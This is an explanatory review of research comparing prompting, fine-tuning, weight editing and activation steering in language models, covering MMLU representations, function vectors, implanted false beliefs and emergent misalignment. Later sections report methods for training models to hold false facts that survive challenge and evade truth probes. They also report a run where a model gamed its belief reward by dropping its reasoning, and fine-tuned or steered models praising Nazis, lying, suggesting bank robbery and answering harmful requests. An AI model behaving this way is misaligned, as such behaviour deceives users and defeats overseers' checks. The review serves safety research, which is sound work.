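A few examples in the prompt can raise a model's test score by about as much as a short fine-tuning run. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found that the two methods organised hidden states differently in the smaller models they studied.

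The researchers used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, each answered with A, B, C or D. They kept 9,181 questions and recorded the state of the prompt's last token at every layer. In one condition, the original model was given up to five solved examples before each question. In the other, a version fine-tuned with LoRA was given only the question. The researchers trained this version on 1,065 or 1,439 questions, depending on the model, aiming for about the same accuracy as the original model reaches with five examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

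| Model | Question alone | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.5 | 45.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.5 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.9 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.1 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.0 | 78.5 | 79.0 |

### Clusters by subject and clusters by answer

Doimo and colleagues looked for clusters, meaning places where hidden states crowd together. For each state they found the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour and estimated the density there as

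density = 16 / (N × V)

where N is the number of states and V is the volume of a ball with that distance as its radius. To compute V they used the number of dimensions the states really occupy, which was never much above 20, instead of the thousands of entries in each state. Each peak in density defines a cluster, unless the dip between it and a neighbouring peak is small enough to be due to chance.

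They then compared the clusters with the 57 subjects and with the four answer letters, using the adjusted Rand index. This index takes every pair of questions and checks whether both groupings put the pair together or both keep it apart. If R is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree and E is the share expected by chance, the index is

(R − E) / (1 − E)

so 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match. The correction matters because most pairs of questions come from different subjects, which makes R high even for random clusters. If R is 0.98 and E is 0.96, the index is only 0.5.

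| Model | Match with subjects, question alone | Match with subjects, five examples | Match with answers, five examples | Match with answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 0.25 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |

The model's internal states cluster most closely by subject in the early layers and by answer in the late ones. With five examples in the prompt, the states in Llama 3 8B formed 77 clusters at layer 4 of 32, and 75 of these drew more than 80% of their members from one subject. Related subjects, such as statistics and machine learning, had neighbouring clusters. Fine-tuning changed the early layers little, and the clusters there were fewer and more mixed than with the five examples. Around layer 17, the number of clusters fell sharply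 under both methods. After that, the fine-tuned model's states formed four or five large clusters, most of them dominated by one answer letter.

The states may have clustered by subject partly because prompts on the same subject shared most of their text. MMLU supplies five worked examples per subject, and testers normally use the ones from the question's own subject. If Doimo and colleagues did the same, every chemistry question followed the same five chemistry examples in varying order. Using examples from mixed subjects would test this explanation.

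With five examples, Llama 3 8B chose the right letter as often as the fine-tuned version did, so its states must have carried the answer even though their clusters matched the answers poorly. To pick a letter, the output step only needs a state to lie on the correct side of a boundary, which can happen without the states forming separate clusters.

Still, the differences are more than a constant shift, because all these measures depend on distances between states, and adding the same vector to every state at a layer would not change them. Doimo and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B on a second set of about 6,700 questions, although there the fine-tuned model's match with answers was only about 0.15.

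### Which layers fine-tuning changes

Doimo and colleagues measured where fine-tuning changed each model by calculating what share of each question's nearest neighbours remained neighbours after training. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, this share fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. In Llama 3 70B, it fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33 of 80.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main change occurs in much later layers. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then dropped to about 0.94. The distance between the two versions' average states, which CKA ignores, was below 1 for most of the model but exceeded 12 at the end. The states also grow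 much larger in the last layers, which probably explains part of that increase.

One paper seems to show that fine-tuning rearranges half the model, and the other that it barely changes most of it. Much of this difference comes from how they measured change. CKA mainly reflects the few directions along which states vary most, whereas small movements can be enough to change a state's nearest neighbours. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the states over all the tokens in a text, and they studied general instruction tuning rather than training on one kind of question. The papers agree only that the change is larger toward the output.

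The layers whose states change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA to only one fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers, away from both ends of the network, the model solved 37.5% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when they applied it to every layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all of them. Changing the weights of a middle layer alters the states of every later layer, so a large difference near the output can result from a change much earlier in the network.

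### The same examples in the prompt and in training

Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds of times more questions than they put in a prompt, whereas *IA2* uses the same examples for both. In Qwen3 4B and two small Llama 3.2 models, the attention outputs under prompting and fine-tuning were most alike near the first and last layers and least alike in the middle.

The methods also led to different behavior. With four examples, Qwen3 4B judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 85.4% of the time when the examples were in the prompt, but only 65.2% of the time after training on them. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was also larger after training, at 0.22 instead of 0.13. Training the model first to reproduce the prompted activations and then on the answers raised accuracy to 90.4% and reduced the gap to 0.06.

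A weight change can bring a model closer to its prompted state, but ordinary training on the same examples doesn't seem to produce that change. The LoRA updates from ordinary training were almost at right angles to those from activation matching. This evidence would be stronger with a comparison of two ordinary runs from different random starts, because vectors trained for the same function can also be nearly at right angles.

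Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared only behaviour, but in 18 models and under tighter control. They invented grammars that generate strings of symbols and gave each model the same strings, without instructions, either in a prompt or as training data. They then tested whether the model assigned higher probability to valid strings than to strings with one error, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model scored above 0.99 with enough fine-tuning. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, scores ranged from below 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B to above 0.75 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

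Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the two methods found the same strings difficult. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the methods diverge as the model learns the language better. That is plausible, but valid strings may also become more equal in difficulty once a model knows the grammar, and that narrower range would by itself lower the correlation.

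Results on generalisation are mixed. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally used information more flexibly when it was in the prompt than when they had trained on it. In the experiments with invented grammars, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on languages with altered rules, and both handled only the smallest alteration.

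Fine-tuning can sometimes strengthen the same internal arrangement that appears when a model learns in context. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, had models choose "left" or "right" for made-up words such as "baf", then reversed all the correct answers without warning. In some sessions, a model worked out the reversal from a single mistake. In those sessions, its hidden states represented the current rule along a direction that was much the same for different words. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task made this direction about 33% more consistent. This is a similarity in two or three summary measures, which is much weaker than a match between states.

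### Building a task vector from attention heads

In all these comparisons with fine-tuning, the prompt supplied examples or a record of earlier trials. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether an instruction has the same internal effect as examples. Both kinds of prompt worked well on about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 84.6% with ten examples and 85.1% with the five best instructions for each task.

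Their tool was the function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. For examples, the recipe is as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples, keep those it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers within the examples so that they no longer show the task, and record the probability of the correct answer to the test question.
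3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in that probability is the head's causal effect.
4. Pick the 20 heads with the largest effects across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

The sum is a steering vector for the task. Davidson and colleagues added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for step 2 they used three other kinds of uninformative prompt: strings of tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They averaged the causal effects over all three.

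### How far the heads overlap

Of the 20 attention heads chosen with examples and the 20 chosen with instructions, 7 were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. These counts were the same for the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model. Choosing heads at random would give an average overlap of about 0.6 heads in the 3B model, which has 672, and 0.4 in the 8B model, which has 1,024. The two kinds of prompt therefore use some of the same heads, but most of the top heads differ.

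Noise in selecting the heads is unlikely to explain this, because the instruction heads changed little between short and long instructions or between the three uninformative prompts. In the heads on both lists, outputs for short and long instructions were also more alike than outputs for instructions and examples.

Comparing only the top 20 heads may exaggerate the difference between instructions and examples. The top heads for examples had average effects two to five times as large as those of the top heads for instructions, which suggests that an instruction works through more heads, each with a smaller effect. If so, a list of 20 leaves out more of an instruction's effect, and examples may also use some of the missing heads.

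### Adding one vector or both

When the prompt contained no instruction, the instruction vector raised accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50%. That is a large effect for one vector, but a real instruction can reach 85%. Both kinds of vector did worse in the setting meant for the other, and the drop was larger for the instruction vector.

Adding both vectors at the same layer worked better than adding either one in three of the four main models. The gain may partly reflect different information in the two vectors, but adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of it comes from steering more strongly. Davidson and colleagues leave open how large that part is.

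The researchers also built vectors from the heads chosen with instructions, using those heads' average outputs on examples, and from the heads chosen with examples, using their average outputs on instructions. Both mixtures did worse than vectors whose heads and outputs came from the same kind of prompt. The first mixture usually lost less accuracy, and the researchers conclude that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from examples, while example heads matter less for instructions. As a control, they built vectors from unrelated heads or from those with the smallest effects, and these did no better than using no vector.

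The causal effects give a less clear picture of this asymmetry. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the average effects of a head, in percentage points of probability, were:

| Heads chosen with | Effect when the task comes from examples | Effect when it comes from an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Davidson and colleagues point out that instruction heads have a larger effect with examples (0.37) than example heads have with instructions (0.19). But these effects are 25% and 28%, respectively, of what the best heads achieve in each setting. In the other three main models, the example heads keep a clearly larger share than the instruction heads. The claimed asymmetry may arise partly because examples produce stronger effects in whichever heads are measured.

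Fine-tuning also affects the two kinds of prompt differently. In OLMo 2 7B, vectors made from examples already worked in the base model, whereas instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. In three models, instruction vectors from the tuned version worked nearly as well in the base version. Instruction tuning therefore seems to add a way of identifying a task from instructions without much changing how the model identifies one from examples.

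These results cover only short answers to simple tasks and one way of extracting a task representation. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that there could be a common representation that function vectors don't capture.

### Which prompt to compare with

Prompts can produce different internal states even when they all work by giving the model something to continue. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next in Gemma 2 27B. When the prompt was a random walk over a hidden grid of words, a longer prompt made the path straighter in the middle layers, and the model became better at predicting the next word. With question-and-answer examples, the path straightened at the repeated formatting between question and answer. It showed no consistent change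 at the answers, although the analysis included only correct ones. The paper concludes that in-context learning is "not a monolithic process", but it did not test whether the straightening causes anything.

Researchers comparing prompting with another method therefore have to specify what kind of prompt they used. The persona formula, for instance, is based on prompting with examples. Per-token steering came closer to a prompt's states than a paraphrase did, but that prompt gave instructions. Neither result necessarily holds for the other kind of prompt.

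Comparing a fine-tuned model's states with those produced by prompting also requires a baseline. As with steered states, this can be the difference between the states produced by paraphrases of the same prompt. A looser baseline is the difference between the states produced by an instruction and by examples of the same task. If the fine-tuned model's states are no further from those produced by examples than the instruction's states are, then by this measure fine-tuning differs from prompting no more than the two kinds of prompt differ from each other.

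The MMLU experiment allows a rough version of this check, because it includes prompts with and without examples. In the late layers of Llama 3 70B, the match between clusters and answers was about 0.45 after fine-tuning, 0.35 to 0.40 with five examples, and 0.05 with the question alone. Adding examples to the prompt therefore made a bigger difference than replacing them with fine-tuning. In Llama 3 8B, both prompts stayed far below the fine-tuned model's 0.25, so at that size fine-tuning did differ from both kinds of prompting.

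## False facts implanted by prompt, by editing and by training

Unlike a multiple-choice task, a false fact usually conflicts with something the model has already learned. If a prompt states that bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes, the weights still encode the usual figure of 350°F, and the model can still use it. Training might overwrite that knowledge or only suppress it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by prompting, by editing the weights directly and by training. They measured belief depth, their term for how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training, by testing whether the model uses the fact in distantly related tasks, whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and whether its hidden states represent the fact the way they represent true ones. "Belief" in this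 work is shorthand for these measurements.

### Three ways to implant a fact

The facts ranged from absurd to quite believable:

- Nine were egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.
- Five were subtle, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Five concerned events before the model's training cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down an offer from the LIV tour in 2022.
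- Five concerned events after the cutoff, about which the model had learned nothing that could contradict them.

Each fact came with a background story of several paragraphs, so that its consequences would be consistent with one another. For the prompting method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (text placed before the conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.

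The editing method was AlphaEdit, which treats a matrix W in one MLP as a lookup table. Let k be the model's state for a subject such as cake baking. AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ that makes the matrix return a vector v for the new answer, without affecting a large sample of other facts:

(W + Δ)k = v, and Δk₀ = 0 for every reference state k₀

For a single edit, the smallest change that satisfies both conditions is

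Δ = (v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / |Pk|²

where Pk is the part of k at right angles to all the reference states. Without P, this is the same kind of formula that replaces a prompt with a weight change for one token.

The training method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which Anthropic researchers had described earlier in 2025. A language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, and the target model is trained to predict their text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each per fact, and a rank-64 LoRA. A rank-1 LoRA also worked well, but only after ten passes over the documents instead of one.

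Training on the documents alone made the model mention the fact in unrelated conversations. To reduce this, the researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also started each synthetic document with a short marker that the model was not trained to predict, so the model learned to mention the fact mainly when the marker was present.

### Using a fact and defending it

To test whether a model used the cake fact, Slocum and colleagues might ask it to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses.

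Prompting and document training both did well on these tasks, although they did less well with egregious facts on the practical ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed, but this was outside its normal use. It takes a short claim with a subject, an old answer and a new answer, so the researchers had to break each story into single sentences. Short sentences left the model unable to connect the pieces, and long ones mixed unrelated words into the state k. The failure therefore shows that AlphaEdit is poor at implanting stories, but it may still be able to change a single association.

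When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while trained models mostly kept to it. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the error in a passage based on the false fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns, and trained models sometimes tried to persuade it in return.

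One implanted fact was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. When the researchers told the prompted model to answer according to what it actually believed, it correctly replied that voters had rejected the amendment. The trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

Some of this contrast comes from where the fact is stored. The model can be instructed to ignore a prompted fact because it is part of the text, whereas a trained fact is not. But the test also shows that the true answer was still available to the prompted model, and that the same instruction did not elicit it from the trained one.

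More reasoning did not help the trained models reject the false facts either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3 32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a fact before answering in at most 10% of cases.

Some kinds of text can weaken a model's belief in a false fact it was trained on. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models' belief in the false fact fell substantially. The original model was swayed just as easily toward the false fact when the search returned the false account.

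The least plausible facts were also the least firmly implanted. A model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Adding the convincing system prompt to a trained model did not reliably strengthen belief, and it clearly weakened belief in the egregious facts. Distilled models can similarly get worse when given the prompt that their training replaced.

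### Belief or role-play?

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the false fact. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post about an earlier study of document training, argues that putting a false fact in the system prompt doesn't make a model believe it in any sense that matters. If such a prompt scores well on a test of belief, that counts against the test. By this reasoning, the smart oven and bakery budget tests show little, and the challenges provide most of the evidence.

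Slocum and colleagues tried to rule out role-play by telling the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model kept up the pretence well on direct questions, but much less well when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. It also dropped the pretence more readily than the trained model when a wrong answer would cause real harm, at least for subtle facts and events before the cutoff.

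So the trained model is not simply doing what a model does when told to pretend, though it might still be role-playing in some less obvious way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an implanted belief may still be role-play or depend on context, and that checking whether the model really holds it takes essentially the same methods as checking what an ordinary model believes. The model that used the cubic law in one setting and rejected it in another is an example of a belief that depends on context.

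### What the probes can tell apart

Hidden states offer a check that doesn't rely on what the model writes. A truth probe is a linear classifier that takes a hidden state h and estimates the probability that the statement behind it is true:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on layer 35 of each altered model, using 200 simple statements about which category a thing belongs to. They applied it to pairs of answers, one consistent with the implanted fact and one with the truth. An implanted fact counted as a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

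Prompting and document training both succeeded on most of the false facts, but not the most egregious ones. By this measure, the prompted and trained models were in much the same state, although they behaved differently when challenged. This may be because the probe detects which answer the current text supports, whether or not the model would keep to that answer under challenge. When the researchers added the instruction to doubt what the model had learned, the probe's output changed more for prompted facts than for trained ones.

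A second probe was less likely to mistake implanted falsehoods for truths because its training data included other implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and left another 20 facts alone. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. They included implanted true facts to prevent the probe from simply detecting traces of synthetic documents.

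Slocum and colleagues call this an adversarial probe. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only some of those implanted by document training, namely all the facts about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The egregious and subtle facts remained distinguishable from true ones even after training.

Neither result is conclusive. An implanted fact that the probe can't distinguish from true ones may still differ from them along some direction that the probe missed, since the probe had only 59 topics to learn from and each state has 4,096 entries. And even when the probe can distinguish an implanted fact from true ones, the model may still believe it. The researchers found that the probe's direction responded to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal or unsurprising a statement was, as well as to falsehood. The synthetic documents used words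 expressing surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected their style. The association with surprise also appeared in behaviour, since a trained model often named the implanted fact when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs.

### When training on a falsehood leaves no belief

The text around a false document partly determines what a model learns from it. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Although the original model easily recognised the notice when asked about it, training on these documents still implanted the false facts, except the egregious ones.

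A different addition, a system prompt, prevented the belief altogether. The researchers trained a model on conversations that treated the false fact as true, each under a system prompt that described the false story and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role and did not change its ordinary answers.

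The system prompt may also protect the model in a simpler way, by shrinking the training signal. If a token has probability p, the training signal on its score is proportional to 1 − p. If the system prompt raises the probability of "450" from 0.01 to 0.95, the signal shrinks from 0.99 to 0.05, and training changes the weights little. This can't be the whole explanation, because a notice that summarised the false story in advance should have shrunk the signal similarly, but it protected the model much less.

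### One model that accepts any fact in a tag

Training can also change how a model uses its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single Qwen3-8B model to treat any fact inside a certain tag as something it already knew. Their method needs one training run for all facts, while document training normally needs a new run for each. Unlike methods that move a prompt into the weights, the method leaves the fact in the prompt.

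Each training example consisted of a false fact inside the tag, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. The model was trained to predict only the document. Sutradhar and Roger added some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, so that the model would otherwise behave normally. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen in training.

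They define the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the system prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Beyond 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. Elsewhere, they report that the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in about 0.54 of responses after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, so the belief rates above seem to include some responses that cite the prompt.

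The number of documents grew along with the number of facts, so the rise could come from longer training. A smaller experiment makes this less likely. With 40 training facts, increasing the documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the share of responses that acted on an unseen fact only from 0.56 to 0.57. The variety of facts therefore seems to matter more than the number of documents.

The unseen facts were easier because they came from the same generator as the training facts. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, the rate without citing was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after training on 4,000.

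The result was less convincing in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After the same kind of training, it acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. It mostly followed the tag openly, as it would an instruction.

### Compared with one trained model per fact

Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. For facts that were not about events after the cutoff, the tag model did nearly as well as these models at working out consequences and making rough estimates. On practical tasks such as fixing code, it cited the prompt much more often than they did. For facts about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, the researchers measured only behaviour and do not claim that the model believes them.

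The tag model was weaker on events after the cutoff in every test. According to the researchers, this is because the model has no memory of these events and so attributes the information to the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that the same kind of fact was the easiest to implant without detection. The lack of a competing memory makes a fact easy to train into the weights, but hard for the model to treat as a memory when the fact is in its prompt.

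The gap was larger when the false facts were challenged. The separately trained models did better in every category of fact when the question itself assumed the truth. Sutradhar and Roger also had a user object twice, the second time citing authoritative sources. In a run with 80 facts, the original model still held to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the tag model in 47%. The tag model did much better than ordinary prompting, but not as well as separate training.

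Training separate models, each on a single false fact, also made them more likely to treat other invented things as real, which a comparison limited to the implanted fact would miss. The researchers asked each model whether things they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, the tag model 0.116 and the separately trained models 0.343. Confidence in things that do exist barely changed.

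### Rewarding the model for not citing its prompt

To make the model cite the tag or the system prompt less often, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning. A response received a reward of 1 if it treated the fact as true and never named either as its source, and 0 otherwise. With this training, the tag model matched the separately trained models on some tests. The training also raised, from 47% to 55%, the share of conversations in which the model stood by the fact after two objections.

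The researchers caution that this reward is almost the same as their main measure of belief, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact more strongly. They used different kinds of questions for the main tests, which helps, but they kept the same measure. An unsuccessful run at a higher learning rate shows how the measure can go wrong, because the model stopped writing almost any reasoning and reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0.

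### Looking for signs of doubt in the middle layers

Because behaviour had become hard to trust, Sutradhar and Roger also read the model's middle layers. The simplest way to do this, the logit lens, multiplies a middle-layer state by the unembedding matrix U, which ignores whatever later layers would do to it. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026, makes an approximate correction for this. For a state h at some layer, it computes

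scores = U × norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's final normalisation and the matrix J approximates how a small change in h would change the final state. The result is a list of tokens that the state points toward, including ones that the model doesn't write.

The researchers took the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer and counted how many were English or Chinese words for falsity, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28 at the end of the tag, just after the model has read the fact.

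| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one fact | The fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Trained on one fact | A false fact from another model's training | 0.324 |
| Tag model | True | 0.010 |
| Tag model | False | 0.013 |

The original model marks a false fact as false immediately after reading it. A model trained on one false fact does not mark that fact but still marks others. The tag model marks none of them, even though these facts were not in its training data. The results were similar when the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, so they are not simply due to the original lens no longer working.

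Much of the difference comes from the tag. Sutradhar and Roger also put well-known false statements in the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model's count was high in both cases, 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models' counts were between 0.31 and 0.34 without the tag and at most 0.01 with it. They could still detect that a statement was false, but hardly did so when it was inside the tag.

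A low count shows an absence of doubt, which is weaker than a sign of belief, because the model may have learned not to check whatever is in the tag. The count also didn't predict which facts the tag model would defend against objections (correlation 0.03), perhaps because nearly all of that model's counts were close to zero. After reinforcement learning, facts with higher counts were somewhat less secure (correlation −0.37).

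Whether a model holds a prompted fact like a trained one therefore depends on the model's training as well as the prompt. The same sentence in the same tag produces signs of doubt in the original Qwen model and almost none in the tag model. Slocum and colleagues' finding that prompted beliefs collapse under challenge applies to a model without this training, and might not hold for models trained differently. The lens tests only for a short list of words, so it also can't show how close the match is. A stricter test would put a fact in the tag for one model, train the same fact into the weights of another, and swap their hidden states while both answered the same question.

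## Harmful personas produced by prompt, by vector and by fine-tuning

Training can change a model's character as well as what it treats as true. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A prompt or a steering vector can also make a model act like a villain, so researchers can compare all three methods on roughly the same trait.

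Insecure code is only one cause of the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on o3-mini. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

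One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training. A character who gives reckless advice about brakes probably gives reckless advice about money too, so making that character more likely is an easy way to fit the fine-tuning data.

### Reading and steering a persona with one vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for a direction that represents such a character. They used some system prompts to elicit a trait and others to suppress it, then took the difference between the model's mean activations in the two cases. The traits included evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and the models included Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

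Such a vector can steer a model, but it can also measure what another method has done. If v has length one, the average of

[h′(x) − h(x)]·v

is how far an intervention moves the hidden states along the persona direction. Here h is the original model's state and h′ is the state with a different prompt or after fine-tuning. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical discussion of this work, the vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. Adding a vector caused misbehaviour and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour.

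*Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that the readings also track prompted traits, rising linearly with the level of a trait written into a system prompt. This is less surprising than the fine-tuning result, because the vectors are computed from contrasting prompts and use none of the fine-tuning data.

Some benign fine-tuning runs come close to adding one vector, but measuring the shift along v can't show whether a given run does. Suppose v points along the first of two axes. A run that shifts every state by (3, 0) and one that shifts every state by (3, 4) both measure 3 along v, although only 36% of the second shift's squared length lies along v.

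Prompts can also fail to reveal a direction that exists. If a model refuses to show a trait, contrasting prompts don't produce the difference needed to find the trait's direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes such a case, in which contrasting prompts failed but a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model worked.

### Features that fine-tuning amplifies

A sparse autoencoder provides candidate directions without anyone having to write contrasting prompts. It approximates a hidden state as a sum of feature directions,

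h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed vector and most of the amounts aᵢ are zero for any given token. Wang and colleagues trained one with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, picked out 1,000 features whose average amounts had risen, and steered with each of them.

The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona" feature because it usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona also activate the feature. Prompting, steering and fine-tuning can therefore all act through one feature, which is the best evidence that they have something in common inside the model.

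The feature can give early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already clearly more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

But one feature doesn't account for everything these models do. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Wang and colleagues compared the mix of bad behaviours in each fine-tuned model with the mix produced by each feature and found no match. Different training data also activated different sets of features. For example, training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm, and training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate understatement.

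Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared a model trained on harmful advice with one trained on good advice about the same subject, to exclude changes due to the subject alone. About a fifth of the features they selected for steering caused misalignment. In three of the models, features chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never caused misalignment, so the effect does not come just from disturbing the model.

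Steering with the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% for any fine-tuned model. Steering can evidently push a model further along a direction than training does. How much a feature shifted during training did not predict how well it worked for steering. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that best caused misalignment did not reliably remove it from models fine-tuned on different subjects. Those models had probably become misaligned partly through some other mechanism.

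### Steering with the average effect of training

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, used fine-tuning to make the steering vector. They trained each model on insecure code, ran the original and trained versions on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference in hidden states at each layer. They added three times this average to the original model's hidden states at selected layers, for the whole prompt and the first few tokens of the reply. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark that received a coherent harmful answer.

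| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

A vector taken from programming requests made every model answer harmful requests on other subjects more often. Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result depends on what the model learned.

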